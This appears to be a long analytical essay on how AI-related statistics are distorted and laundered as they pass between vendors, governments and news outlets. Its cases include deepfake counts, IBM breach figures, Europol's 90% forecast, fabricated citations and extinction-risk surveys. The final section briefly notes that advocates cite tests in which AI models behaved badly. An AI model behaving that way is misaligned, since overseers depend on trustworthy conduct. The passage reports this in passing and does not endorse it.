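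The think tank drew on a study that CEPS, a research institute in Brussels, had helped prepare for the Commission. The study put the cost of meeting the Act's requirements at about €29,000, or 17%, for an AI system costing €170,000. Later that year, in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act*, CEPS researchers objected that the 17% applied only to high-risk systems, which they expected to be perhaps 5% to 15% of all AI systems, and only to companies that weren't already meeting any of the law's requirements. Many developers already test their systems and keep records, so their additional costs would be lower.

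The €400,000 figure seems to be the sum of the top estimate for setting up a quality management system, €330,000, and a year's maintenance at €71,400. A company that already had such a system would pay much less. The proposal also required the provider of a high-risk AI system to have the quality management system, so a small business that only bought and used the AI would not normally have needed one.

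CEPS was right about how to read its own study, but its numbers were also projections. They depended on assumed working hours and wages, and nobody could reliably count high-risk systems before legislators settled the definition. The €31 billion figure is weaker because it applies a worst case to companies that don't fit it. It is also a gross cost that doesn't subtract the value of any harm the law might prevent.

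### Forecasts as planning tools and as persuasion

Consultancies can reply that critics are treating scenarios as predictions. PwC wrote that it designed its 2025 modelling "not to produce a singular prediction" but to show what follows from different assumptions. Scenarios can be useful even when nobody knows how likely they are. A finance ministry could check whether its budget would survive a gain of only 1%, and an electricity company could plan capacity to build only if demand rose quickly. Explicit assumptions, even rough ones, are also easier to criticise than an official's unexplained optimism.

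This defence works for readers who see the whole range. The 2025 headline gives only the top figure, and PwC attached no probabilities to the three outcomes, so a reader can't tell whether 15% is more likely than 1%. The defence is weaker for the older forecast. PwC did describe the $15.7 trillion as the potential "size of the economic prize", and warned that recessions, trade policy and other shocks could hide the effect in future growth figures. But it also expressed "strong confidence" in its estimate and concluded by urging businesses to act immediately.

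Both publications promote PwC's services. The technical report ends by offering help with AI strategy, and the 2025 press release introduces a product for managing AI agents. A firm that sells advice on adopting AI gains more from high estimates of AI's economic benefits than from low ones, though this doesn't show that anyone adjusted the results.

In *The business of expectations* (2010), the sociologists Neil Pollock and Robin Williams studied industry analysts such as Gartner. They called them "promissory organisations" because these firms make and sell expectations about technology. They asked why some of these promises influence the market while many others change very little. They drew on the idea of performativity, which holds that describing a market can change how people in it behave. For example, if enough buyers believe a technology will become standard, their purchases may make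 it standard.

A forecast of AI's benefits could work in the same way. If governments and companies invest because they expect trillions in growth, some growth may follow, and the forecast may become more accurate even if its method was poor. This would be hard to show for the $15.7 trillion forecast. Australia committed A$124.1 million to its action plan, according to GovTech Review, but the minister's use of the "$20 trillion" figure doesn't show that the government would have spent less without it.

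## How figures change as official documents repeat them

As governments quoted PwC's forecast, they dropped its "up to" and may also have made it more credible. Readers who would be wary of a number from a consultancy or a security company might accept it from a ministry, even if the ministry's staff copied it from the company's website.

### What counts as laundering

A figure is laundered when it gains authority as official documents repeat it, without anyone adding evidence. For example, a ministry launders a company's figure by copying it into a press release. It isn't laundering when a statistics office checks the company's data and publishes what it finds, because the figure then has better support.

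Misquotation changes a number or the words around it. It often accompanies laundering, but either can happen alone. A ministry can quote a figure accurately and still launder it by making it look more official. Fabrication means inventing a number, its data or its source, as the people behind the fake Op4G and Slice survey responses did. Officials can later launder an invented figure without knowing it is fake.

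A legitimate summary also leaves things out. But its readers can still tell who produced the figure and what it covers, and they would reach much the same conclusion from the full version.

### How the wording changes

Six changes are common when people repeat a figure:

- A qualifier goes missing, such as "up to", "could" or "in our sample".
- A projection turns into an observation. Once the year in question is over, "will" becomes "did", although nobody has counted anything.
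- The scope widens, for instance from one company's customers to all companies.
- The verb gets stronger, so that AI "drives" an attack in which someone used a chatbot.
- The figure acquires a new apparent source, usually whoever repeated it most recently.
- Citations become circular. Two documents cite each other, or a number returns to the industry that produced it under someone else's name, and one estimate looks like two.

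The sociologist Joel Best called garbled figures "mutant statistics" in *Damned Lies and Statistics* (2001). In the book's best-known example, the Children's Defense Fund, a US advocacy group, wrote in 1994 that the number of American children killed by guns each year had doubled since 1950. A journal article the next year said the number had doubled *every year* since 1950. Even if only one child had died in 1950, annual doubling would mean about 35 trillion deaths in 1995. Best attributed many such changes to people repeating numbers they didn't fully understand.

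Andone (2022), in *On Numerical Arguments in Policymaking*, examines how officials use numbers in arguments. Andone lists five fallacies: exaggerating a number, minimising or underreporting it, using numbers to discredit opponents, misreading statistical results, and cherry-picking. A common misreading is to report that a risk has doubled without mentioning that it was tiny to begin with. For underreporting, Andone cites Chinese local governments that underreported their air pollution between 2015 and 2017. Andone follows the philosopher Jeremy Bentham in counting an argument as a fallacy if it tends to mislead, "with or without design".

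Some of these categories are debatable. Andone's example of exaggeration is a worst-case estimate of Covid infections in Germany, but a worst case is sensible to plan for if officials label it as one. The list also covers what one speaker does with a number, so it is less useful for a figure that changes slightly in each of several documents, where each new version looks close enough to the last.

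### The eight million deepfakes

According to the British government, people shared eight million deepfakes in 2025, up from 500,000 in 2023. The 2023 figure probably came from DeepMedia, a US company. Bright Defense's *Deepfake Statistics* credits "DeepMedia via Reuters" for an estimate of roughly 500,000 video and voice deepfakes shared on social media worldwide in 2023. Proofly, another vendor, also credits DeepMedia. Neither explains how DeepMedia arrived at the number.

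DeepMedia had a commercial interest in the subject. Its presentation *Empowering Research with AI-Driven Media Forensics and Detection* (2023) describes a business that generates synthetic audio and video for translation and detects manipulated media. It lists five government contracts.

Bright Defense doesn't identify the Reuters story. One candidate is *Deepfaking it* (Ulmer and Tong, 2023), an article on the coming US election published on 30 May 2023. If the estimate dates from then, even the 500,000 was largely a projection, because seven months of the year remained.

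The figure of eight million appeared in *Innovating to detect deepfakes and protect the public*, the UK government's case study about its work with detection companies. The trade press reported the case study as new in February 2025. A year later the government used the figure in a press release, *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats*, and two weeks after that in another case study, *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes*.

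| Date | The government's wording | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| By February 2025 | "a projected eight million will be shared in 2025" | Projection |
| 5 February 2026 | "8,000,000 deepfakes are estimated to have been shared" | Estimate of past events |
| 19 February 2026 | "around eight million deepfakes were shared" | Observation |

An actual count of deepfakes at the end of 2025 would be very unlikely to match a round projection from a year earlier. None of the three documents gives a source or method for the number or specifies which countries it covers, though the government may have unpublished evidence. The last document also blames the rise in deepfakes for a higher risk of scams and for damaged trust in what people see and hear.

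A simple calculation does produce the figure. If the number of deepfakes doubles every six months, it doubles four times in two years:

500,000 × 2⁴ = 8,000,000

Proofly describes the figure of eight million as "consistent with" doubling every six months. This is a weaker claim than saying it was calculated that way, and no British document confirms that it was. If this was the method, the result depends almost entirely on the assumed growth rate. Doubling every eight months would give four million, and doubling every four months would give 32 million.

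The definition of a deepfake has also changed. DeepMedia's estimate of 500,000 for 2023 reportedly covered video and voice. The British press release defines deepfakes as fake images, videos and audio, but still compares the eight million with DeepMedia's estimate. Including images would presumably have made the 2023 figure much larger, so the two numbers may not measure the same thing.

### From projection to "government figures"

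News outlets cited a new source for the number. Shepparton News, an Australian newspaper, attributed it to "government figures". So did the IET, the British engineering institution, although it kept the word "projected". West Midlands News' *UK leads global fight against deepfake threat* did not call the number an estimate and gave it as "more than eight million".

Qualifiers around the number disappeared too. The first case study called deepfakes "arguably the greatest challenge of the online age". Biometric Update left out "arguably" in its headline, *UK government declares deepfakes ‘greatest challenge of the online age’*.

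Vendors then cited the government for the projection. In *1,500% Surge in Deepfakes*, Colman attributed it to "a recent UK government study". Colman runs Reality Defender, a deepfake detection company, and thought the number small compared with the company's own observations. The figure probably came from another detection company, and it had never been government research.

Other articles credited another vendor, DeepStrike. In Fortune (2025), the computer scientist Siwei Lyu attributed both the 500,000 and the eight million to DeepStrike, along with annual growth "nearing 900%". That rate doesn't fit the two figures, because growth of 900% means a tenfold increase each year, which would have produced 50 million deepfakes by 2025. IBTimes UK's *Celebrity Deepfake Scams Explode as AI Passes 8M Files* also credited DeepStrike, but replaced deepfakes that people share with "global deepfake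 production".

DeepStrike has since said that the number is not its own. In *Deepfake Statistics 2026*, a page updated in November 2026, Khalil (2025) explains that earlier versions only reported the estimate, and names the British government as its source. Khalil adds that the two figures imply roughly fourfold growth a year. The update removes the wrong credit to DeepStrike, but it still presents the number as a government estimate, when the government apparently extended or copied a vendor's number.

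Smaller websites attributed all the deepfakes to Britain. Parameter reported that about eight million "deepfake incidents" had occurred there, and AlienWP said people had shared around eight million in the UK. Both called this nearly four times the 2023 figure, but it is sixteen times that figure. They may have mistaken one year's growth for two years' growth. Identity Week made a different error, describing the eight million as "an increase of 500,000 from 2023". A reader of these versions could conclude that the 2023 total was 500,000, two million or 7.5 million.

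Khalil is right that no authoritative count of deepfakes exists. Narrower counts do, but they measure different things:

- TRT World's *AI and deepfakes* (2024) gives a figure of at least 95,820 deepfake videos found online in 2023.
- Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues (2026), in *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement*, analysed 231 confirmed deepfakes from social media around the 2024 US election.
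- According to Khalil, the vendor Resemble AI linked 3.46 million files to 821 attacks reported in the news in the first half of 2026. A single tool produced much of that total.

None of these shows that eight million is too high. Resemble AI's six-month total is almost half of that and includes only cases that reached the news, so the real number for 2025 could be well above eight million. The figure is unreliable because nobody outside the government can tell what it measures or how it was obtained.

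### What data on harm show

Even an accurate count of deepfakes would be a poor guide to harm, because a harmless parody and a fake nude of a schoolgirl each count as one. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) compiles evidence by type of harm for 2022 to 2026, using FBI complaint data, victim surveys, an incident database, news reports and records from the Internet Watch Foundation, which monitors child sexual abuse imagery. The main harms were sexual images that people made of others they knew, phone scams with cloned voices, and fraud that exploited victims' emotions.

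The foundation assessed 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. In South Korea, a wave of sexual deepfakes in August 2024 affected more than 500 schools and thousands of victims, and over 80% of the identified suspects were minors. In the largest fraud that Raza describes, an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25 million after a video call in which every other participant was fake.

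Many people predicted that deepfake videos of politicians would disrupt elections, and researchers and officials spent 2022 to 2024 preparing for this. Raza found no documented case in which such a video changed a national result in 2024. The closest case was an audio recording released shortly before Slovakia's 2023 election.

Raza acknowledges that all these sources have some reporting bias and claims to show only the direction and rough size of the harms. The foundation's figures, for example, cover only material it assessed, so they would rise if it received more reports or searched harder. The 260-fold increase also seems less reliable because it starts from only 13 videos. Still, 3,443 such videos are alarming on their own, and the evidence identifies victims, which a total of eight million does not.

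Raza classified 389 research papers on detecting particular kinds of deepfake. Of these, 276 (71%) dealt with faked video of public figures, and only one dealt mainly with intimate images made by the victim's peers. That comparison would be more useful than any total to a government deciding which detection tools to fund.

The British government's plans don't depend on the estimate of eight million either. The press release containing that estimate also announced a ban on "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, and a law against creating intimate deepfakes of adults without their consent. Both measures address harms for which Raza has better evidence.

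### IBM's one in six

The British documents give no source for their number. The House Committee on Homeland Security stated in its 2025 snapshot that one in six data breaches that year "involved attacks driven by artificial intelligence", but it credited IBM, so readers can compare the committee's sentence with the original.

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* is based on interviews with 3,470 people at 600 organisations that had suffered a breach between March 2024 and February 2025. The Ponemon Institute, a research organisation, conducted the interviews, and IBM sponsored the research, analysed the data and published the results. IBM wrote in the executive summary that 16% of breaches "reportedly involved attackers using AI", which is about 96 of the 600 organisations if each is counted once. The most common uses were AI-generated phishing or other messages (37%) and deepfakes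 (35%).

The stronger verb the committee used came from IBM. A few pages after "reportedly", IBM described the same result as "1 in 6" breaches "involving AI-driven attacks". IBM was more careful in its press release, where it wrote that 16% of "breaches studied" involved attackers "using AI tools" (IBM, 2025).

The committee made two changes of its own. It applied the result to data breaches in general instead of the ones IBM had studied, and it dated those breaches to 2025, although ten of the twelve months in IBM's study fell in 2024.

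IBM's report includes a list of limitations that rules out the general claim:

- The sampling wasn't scientific, so margins of error "can't be applied to this data".
- Nobody tested whether organisations that declined to take part differed from those that agreed.
- IBM believes the sample leaned towards organisations with more mature privacy or security programmes.
- Respondents may not have given accurate answers.

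The last of these matters especially for AI, because victims often can't tell whether an attacker used AI. The true share could be higher or lower than 16%.

IBM also left out very small and very large breaches. The largest in the study exposed 113,620 records. The committee's snapshot includes IBM's average cost for a US breach, $10 million, a page before a list of notable attacks. That list includes an attack on Yale New Haven Health that compromised the data of about 5.6 million people and one on UnitedHealth that affected 100 million. Both would have been far too big for the study. The US average comes from only about 66 organisations, because 11% of those in the study were American.

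The snapshot contrasts the US cost with the global average but doesn't mention that the global average had fallen by 9%, its first drop in five years. One might call this cherry-picking, though a US committee has an obvious reason to prefer the US figure.

The committee could have summarised the result accurately in hardly any more words: "Of 600 breached organisations that IBM studied, 16% reported that attackers had used AI." A determined reader can still find IBM's report and its limitations from the committee's version, which is not possible with the British documents. But anyone who cites the committee alone presents a result from an unscientific sample as a finding of Congress.

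### Whether reliable numbers spread further

*When Numbers Travel*, a chapter of the anthropologist Biruk's *Cooking Data* (2018), traces how a poorly supported claim and a much better supported number moved through AIDS policy in Malawi at about the same time.

Malawi's National AIDS Commission claimed, with little support, that "harmful cultural practices" such as initiation rites were spreading HIV. Its 2009 prevention strategy, which described itself as evidence-based, called these practices "well-documented factors". To prepare for the strategy, the commission had hired an American epidemiologist and a Malawian demographer to review the evidence. The demographer pointed to several studies of cultural practices, but none had tested anyone for HIV. The best known had surveyed 262 people and held 99 focus groups, and most of its numbers showed how many respondents were familiar with each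 practice.

Biruk had helped collect data for one of the other studies. In one interview, a boy said that the man who circumcised initiates used a new knife for each of them. The interviewer kept suggesting that the man might have reused a knife, and the boy kept saying no.

The epidemiologist then prepared slides with modelled estimates of how people were becoming infected. None of these estimates concerned harmful cultural practices, but by the time the demographer presented the findings to the commission, the slides listed culture and sex between generations among the drivers of the epidemic. Yet the same presentation showed that fewer than 1% of girls aged 15 to 17 had had sex outside marriage with a man at least ten years older.

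Another slide gave initiation rates in the south as 80% for women and 60% for men. A 2004 survey that may have been the source gives 57% and 43%. The survey covered only 12- to 19-year-olds, some of whom might go through initiation later, which could explain its lower figures. The slide gave no source that could settle the question. Another researcher later presented the altered findings at a regional conference.

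Journalists, charities and officials already believed the claim, and groups the commission consulted in 2008 repeated it, so Biruk doesn't argue that these slides alone put cultural practices into the strategy. Policy documents then kept citing earlier policy documents, which is circular citation within a single government. In 2015, an unpublished study of 645 young people found no significant differences in sexual health between those who had been initiated and those who hadn't. An official progress report that year still linked harmful cultural practices to HIV.

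The better number came from HIV tests, whereas the studies of cultural practices hadn't measured infection. In October 2008, an activist told a conference sponsored by the commission that 42 of 200 Malawian men who have sex with men (21%) had HIV, compared with about 12% nationally. The study had a confidence interval and the backing of a US university, and its results appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Its sample wasn't random, because the researchers had recruited men through their acquaintances.

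The audience rejected it anyway. Some insisted that no such men existed in Malawi, one called the findings "hearsay", and others asked about the activist's sexual orientation. The commission didn't allocate money to prevention or treatment for these men until 2013.

The activist presented the 21% figure in Mexico, Geneva and elsewhere, and foreign donors and universities paid for more research. Malawi depended heavily on donors, and their support helped to get the group into national policy. The same figure failed with another audience, so its reliability can't explain why it succeeded with this one. The difference more likely came from what each audience already believed and what donors wanted to fund.

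Reliability may still have helped with the foreign audience, since journals and donors would probably have ignored a percentage with no test results behind it. Biruk's two cases and the deepfake and IBM figures can't show how large that effect is. The deepfake and IBM figures are consistent with the evidence from Malawi, though, since both spread easily even though IBM published its method and limitations and the British government published neither. To measure the effect, researchers would have to rate many figures for reliability before knowing which ones spread.

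## Why corrections and expired dates fail to remove a figure

After a public correction, people may still believe a figure, authors may still cite it, and decisions based on it may stand. Corrections reduce belief fairly well but do much less to stop citations or reverse decisions. Forecasts should be easier to remove because their dates eventually pass, but that helps only if people can agree on what would have made the forecast correct.

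### Belief after a correction

In 1994 the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had volunteers read a series of short messages about a warehouse fire. An early message said a closet held oil paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Participants generally remembered the correction, but many still brought up the paint and gas when explaining the fire. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. The effect shrank when the correction came with evidence of another cause, such as arson, which suggests that people hold on to a discredited explanation partly because they have nothing to replace it with.

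In 2020, Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that corrections removed nearly all of the misinformation's influence, leaving a correlation of only 0.05. Corrections worked less well if the misinformation came from a credible source, if people had heard it several times, or if the correction came late. A laundered statistic usually meets all three conditions, so corrections may work less well on figures that ministers have quoted for years than the average from these experiments suggests.

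People can also accept a corrected number without giving up the views that the wrong one encouraged. During the 2017 French presidential campaign, Oscar Barrera and colleagues ran an experiment with 2,480 voters. Some read the far-right candidate Marine Le Pen's misleading claims about refugees, some read official figures, some read both, and some read neither. Voters who read both learned the right figures, but Le Pen's claims still moved them towards her policies and her candidacy. The researchers suspected that even the official figures helped Le Pen by drawing attention to immigration.

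### Citations after a retraction

When a scientific journal retracts a paper, it publishes a notice that readers should not rely on the paper. In 1998 John Budd and colleagues traced 2,034 citations that 235 papers had received after retraction. They read 299 of these citations, and only 19 (6%) mentioned the retraction. In 2021 Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider did the same with 13,252 passages from biomedical papers and found that 5.4% acknowledged the retraction. Two decades of searchable databases had apparently not made authors more likely to mention retractions.

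Policy documents also cite retracted papers. Malkov, Yaqub and Siepel found in 2023 that 2.3% of retracted papers had been cited in policy documents, not far below the 3.9% that Fang and colleagues found for scholarly publications in general, although the two studies used different samples. Approving citations were about twice as common as critical ones, and many appeared after the retraction.

These results come from a system with formal notices and databases that record them. Grey literature mostly has neither, and companies kept quoting the 80% ransomware figure after MIT Sloan took the paper down.

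A claim can also gain authority with no single error for anyone to retract. In 2009 the neurologist Steven Greenberg mapped how scientists had cited the claim that beta amyloid, a protein associated with Alzheimer's disease, damages muscle in people with the disease inclusion body myositis. He traced 675 citations among 242 papers. Four papers with supportive data received 94% of the 214 citations to the original experiments, and six papers whose data weakened or contradicted the claim received the other 6%. Review articles with no new data then repeated the claim, and some authors cited a hypothesis as if it were an established fact. Greenberg also found these distortions in successful applications for US government research grants.

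A scientist who carefully followed the references would have found almost only support for the claim, even though the contrary evidence had been in print for years. Greenberg didn't prove that the claim was false.

### Decisions that stand

In 2022, Yuki Kataoka and colleagues studied medical reviews and treatment guidelines that had relied on clinical trials that journals later retracted. Only 9 of 196 reviews and 2 of 43 guidelines had their results corrected or withdrawn afterward. Some of the other 41 guidelines probably still gave good advice, because a recommendation often depends on several trials. But someone has to redo the analysis to find out, and hardly anyone had done so.

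PwC similarly added a note about the retracted climate paper to its 2025 forecast without recalculating. Leaving a decision alone can be reasonable if there were other grounds for it or if the likely error is too small to justify reopening it. But people seldom record how much each figure mattered to a decision, so nobody knows which decisions to reopen.

### Europol's 90%

In *Facing reality?* (2022), a report on deepfakes, the EU's police agency Europol published one of the most widely repeated forecasts about AI. It wrote that experts estimated that "as much as 90 %" of online content "may be synthetically generated by 2026". The footnote cites *Deepfakes: The Coming Infocalypse*, a 2020 book by the author and consultant Nina Schick, with no page number. A reader might instead attribute the estimate to the more than 80 law enforcement experts Europol had consulted for its work on future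 technology.

Schick also gave the figure in articles and interviews, as a claim about video. In an article for the accountancy body ICAEW, apparently from 2020, Schick wrote that some experts expected 90% of online video to be synthetic within five to seven years, and conceded that this might be "an ambitious estimate". UnHerd published a nearly identical passage at about the same time. Five to seven years from 2020 is 2025 to 2027, and Europol's date of 2026 is in the middle of that range.

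Schick then gave the figure a later date. In *Nina Schick on disinformation and the rise of synthetic media* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), a podcast interview published in April 2021, she called it "a really punchy stat" from experts she had been talking to, and applied it to audiovisual content by the end of the decade. That September, in *Deepfakes* (HI:TECH CAMPUS, 2021), she gave it as over 90% of online video by 2030.

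Europol therefore used a date that Schick had already dropped in interviews, and it extended a claim about video to everything online. Tilburg University's *Deepfakes may in time disrupt society*, an undated press release about research for an institute linked to the Dutch justice ministry, may have done the latter first. It also applies the figure to "all online content", without naming a source. Schick did not name the experts or explain how they reached 90% in any of these pieces. They may have included people who sell synthetic media, since she praised one such company just before giving the number on the podcast, but that is a guess.

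After that, writers credited the number to Europol, which had studied deepfakes but not how much online content AI would generate. Harrison's *Experts* quoted the agency's sentence accurately, under a headline saying that 90% of online content "Will Be AI-Generated by 2026". A year later, *Navigating the AI content boom* (Sevilla, 2023) attributed the number to "a study by Europol". O'Reilly's book chapter, *The Impact of Synthetic Content*, presents it as Europol's own prediction and calls it a "staggering statistic".

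In May 2024 the Norwegian fact-checkers at Faktisk.no (2024) rated Europol's prediction "not verifiable". Seventeen months later, Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) still repeated it, without the qualifiers "as much as" and "may". In September 2026 the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) gave the prediction as 92% in one paragraph and 90% in another.

### What researchers have measured

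With 2026 almost over, good measurements exist to compare with the forecast. The main ones all use Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and software that estimates whether AI wrote a text.

The most quoted study is *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite, which ran 55,400 English-language articles and listicles published since 2020 through three AI detectors and averaged the results. The Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) used random samples of English-language pages of any age. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.1 million pages in all languages and corrected for the detectors' mistakes.

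| Study | What the researchers counted | What made it "AI" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite | New English-language articles, early 2026 | Most of the text | 49.9% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English-language pages of any age, July 2026 | Score of at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | The same, but only pages dated after ChatGPT's release | As above | 35% |
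| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age in all languages, August 2026 | AI-generated or AI-edited text | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages of any age, August 2026 | As above | 32.8% |

Most of the differences come from what the researchers counted. Graphite measured new articles, but much of the web predates ChatGPT. Articles are also only one kind of page, alongside shop listings, forum threads and restaurant opening hours. Pew Research Center's 35% covers a narrower group than it seems to, because Pew could find a publication date on only 10% to 15% of pages.

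It is harder to explain why Bestvater and colleagues at Pew got 10% for English-language pages and Visokay and colleagues got 32.8% a month later, since both used the same archive and the same detector, Open Pangram. Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with under 500 characters of main text, added a second detector and adjusted for AI text that detectors miss, whereas Pew reported the share of pages that its detector flagged. These choices must explain some of the gap, but it's unclear whether they can explain a threefold difference.

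None of the studies measured what people read. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 27.5% of pages from the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses, and on 11.6% of pages from the most connected, such as Wikimedia and the European Union. Graphite found that AI-generated articles mostly don't appear in Google or ChatGPT. AI text therefore probably makes up a smaller share of what an ordinary person reads than of web pages.

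### Whether anyone can score the forecast

Europol's wording makes the forecast almost impossible to disprove. If "as much as" 90% "may" be synthetic, an actual share of 10% or 50% would be consistent with the forecast.

Removing the hedges helps only a little, because "online content" has no agreed unit. Someone could count pages, files, minutes of video or views, so a popular video could count as one file or a billion views. "Synthetic" is just as vague. Europol defined synthetic media as media generated or manipulated using AI. Read literally, that might include most new pictures online, because phones now routinely use AI to sharpen photographs. The forecast could therefore already be true because of edits that would alarm nobody.

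A stricter version of the claim is that in 2026 AI will have written most of the text on 90% of public web pages. That is clearly wrong, because the highest estimate for the whole web is 24%, even counting pages that AI only edited. Visokay and colleagues put the recent increase at 8.1 percentage points a year, and at that rate the share would take another eight years to reach 90%. Graphite has found no real change in the AI share of new articles since early 2025.

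But Schick's original claim was about video, and all three studies measured text. The claim's deadline, five to seven years from 2020, also extends into 2027. Faktisk.no's rating of "not verifiable" still seems right.

Nobody can check the forecast's accuracy, so readers can use the same evidence to support or dismiss it. Graphite's first study, in 2025, estimated that about half of new articles were AI-generated. To Vima, a Greek newspaper, took this as a sign that Europol's forecast "may not be far off". UTS found the same result reassuring because it was so far below the forecast. Both compared a share of articles with a forecast about all content.

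Better measurements haven't replaced bad numbers either, because people misquote the new ones too. TechRadar's *The internet is now mostly written by machines, study finds* describes Graphite's first study, which covered only new articles in English. Graphite's later work used three detectors instead of one and lowered its estimates by an average of 3.3 percentage points, enough to turn a narrow majority into a tie. Slashdot's *One-Third of Web Pages are Now Written With AI, Says Pew Research* applies Pew's figure for recent dated pages to all pages, for which Pew's figure was 10%. But The Next Web (2026) pointed out that the widely quoted number described "a much smaller slice of the internet", and The Decoder's *Misleading claims that most web content is now AI-generated* objected that such studies don't establish who is responsible for a text or why they published it.

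### References that nobody opened

Europol's footnote cites a real book, but some official documents cite sources that don't exist. Nobody who drafted, reviewed or approved those documents can have read those sources. An ordinary faulty footnote is weaker evidence that nobody checked, because someone may have read the right source and pasted the wrong link.

South Africa's government withdrew its draft AI policy 17 days after publishing it in April 2026, according to Rest of World. Six of the draft's 67 references are known to be fabricated. Reviewers probably checked very few of the references. If they had looked up a random half, they would have had less than a 2% chance of missing all six fabrications, and finding one would presumably have made them look up the rest. The minister responsible, Solly Malatsi, thought the most likely explanation was that someone had included AI-generated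 citations "without proper verification", and promised consequences for the people in charge of drafting and quality assurance.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, admitted that two of its 2025 threat reports contained sources invented by AI. Researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule, a German university, counted 26 incorrect footnotes in one of them, about 5% of the total. Not all 26 were invented, so the count doesn't measure how many sources nobody opened. ENISA kept the report and issued a revised version that corrected some of the links, according to Rachel George in Tech Policy Press.

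The Trump administration's report on children's health, published in May 2025, cited studies that didn't exist and drew wrong conclusions from some real ones. Several references contained "oaicite", a marker that ChatGPT can leave behind. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, called the errors "formatting issues", and a corrected version appeared within hours. That was enough time to replace references, but hardly enough to reconsider the conclusions they supported. The administration published its strategy on children's health that September.

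A claim can be true even if the reference cited for it is fake. But a fake reference suggests that the drafters already had their claim and wanted a source for it. If so, removing the reference probably wouldn't change the claim. Only South Africa withdrew the whole document. The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador addressed the cause instead, after the consultancy Deloitte gave it a healthcare report with fake citations. It now requires companies bidding for its contracts to disclose how they intend to use AI.

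### A correction that worked

In April 2004 the US State Department reported that international terrorist attacks had fallen from 198 in 2002 to 190 in 2003, the lowest number since 1969. Officials presented this as evidence that the United States was winning its war on terrorism. The economist Alan Krueger and the political scientist David Laitin went through the list of significant attacks at the back of the department's own report. The list stopped on 11 November, so it left out the bombings in Istanbul later that month, but it still contained more significant attacks than there had been in 2002.

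They published their findings in the Washington Post in May, and Democrats in Congress took up the issue. In June the department admitted the error and issued new figures. Attacks had risen to 208, and 625 people had been killed, about twice the 307 in the first version. Officials could no longer use the report to claim that attacks were falling.

Krueger and Laitin could check the number because the department had printed the incidents behind it, whereas nobody can check the opinions of Schick's unnamed experts. The department's opponents also had a strong reason to press the point in an election year. Most mythical numbers have no opponents with such a strong reason to challenge them. One institution was responsible for the figure and had a better one to replace it with, so people had something else to believe, as in the warehouse experiment. Faktisk.no could tell readers only that the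 90% figure was unverifiable, because nobody had a correct one to offer.

Speed probably helped too. The department corrected itself within two months, before many other documents could have copied the number, while Europol's forecast had circulated for two years before Faktisk.no rated it. But the success didn't last. The next year's count was much higher, and the State Department left the statistics out of its annual report, so another agency had to publish them.

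## Figures from AI safety advocates and AI developers

Campaigners for stricter AI rules benefit from large numbers, as vendors do. They quote surveys in which researchers estimate the odds of human extinction, and tests in which AI models behaved badly. An AI developer may publish evidence that AI is becoming dangerous while assuring officials that its own models are safe. Anthropic does both, and it is the source of several of the best-known figures.

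### The claim about half of AI researchers

In March 2023, Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin wrote in the New York Times that, in a survey of more than 700 leading AI researchers, half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something comparably bad. Harris and Raskin repeated the claim in talks, and it became a standard part of arguments for regulation.

The survey was the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) by AI Impacts, a research group. The group contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two major machine-learning conferences, and 738 responded (17%), some only in part. It asked a random subset for the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, and only 162 people answered. Their median was 10%, so at least half of them, or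 about 81 people, gave 10% or more. The essay's "more than 700" is the number who answered any part of the survey.

AI Impacts asked another random subset about extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances in general. This broader outcome includes every case in which humans lose control, so it can't be less likely, yet the median estimate was lower, at 5%. Grace (2022), who leads the surveys, found this weird. The difference may be noise, or people may find a specific story more convincing than a general one.

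The survey also asked participants to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of AI that outperforms humans at every task. The worst, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", received a median of 5% and a mean of 14%. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that 48% of respondents gave it at least 10%, and another 25% gave it zero. Campaigners could therefore have said "nearly half" without relying on those 162 people, provided they said "extremely bad" instead of "extinction".

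In 2023 AI Impacts invited around 20,000 researchers who had published in six venues to take a survey, and 2,778 (15%) responded. It split the respondents among three versions of the extinction question.

| Survey and question | Median | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, "extremely bad" long-run effect | 5% | 48% |
| 2022, extinction or disempowerment from AI | 5% | Not published in the summary |
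| 2022, the same from losing control of AI | 10% | At least half |
| 2023, "extremely bad" long-run effect | 5% | 38% |
| 2023, three versions of the extinction question | 5%, 5% and 10% | 41.2% to 51.4% |

The share ranges from 38% to 51%, depending on the wording. These results changed slightly as people repeated them. IFLScience called the 5% median a mean. It also quoted the researchers as writing that up to 51.4% of respondents gave "greater than" a 10% chance. They must have meant "at least", because if more than half had answered above 10%, the median would have been above 10%. According to AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, another common mistake is to read the 5% median as meaning that 5% of researchers expect disaster.

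The low response rate matters more than any of these slips. The true share of researchers giving 10% or more would be about 8% if everyone who ignored the 2022 survey would have answered below 10%, and 91% if they would all have answered 10% or more. Neither extreme is plausible, but ruling them out requires knowing something about the people who didn't reply.

Grace gives several reasons in AI Impacts' *FAQ* to think that worried researchers didn't dominate the responses. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 95% of the people who answered at least one question reached the end. The best evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

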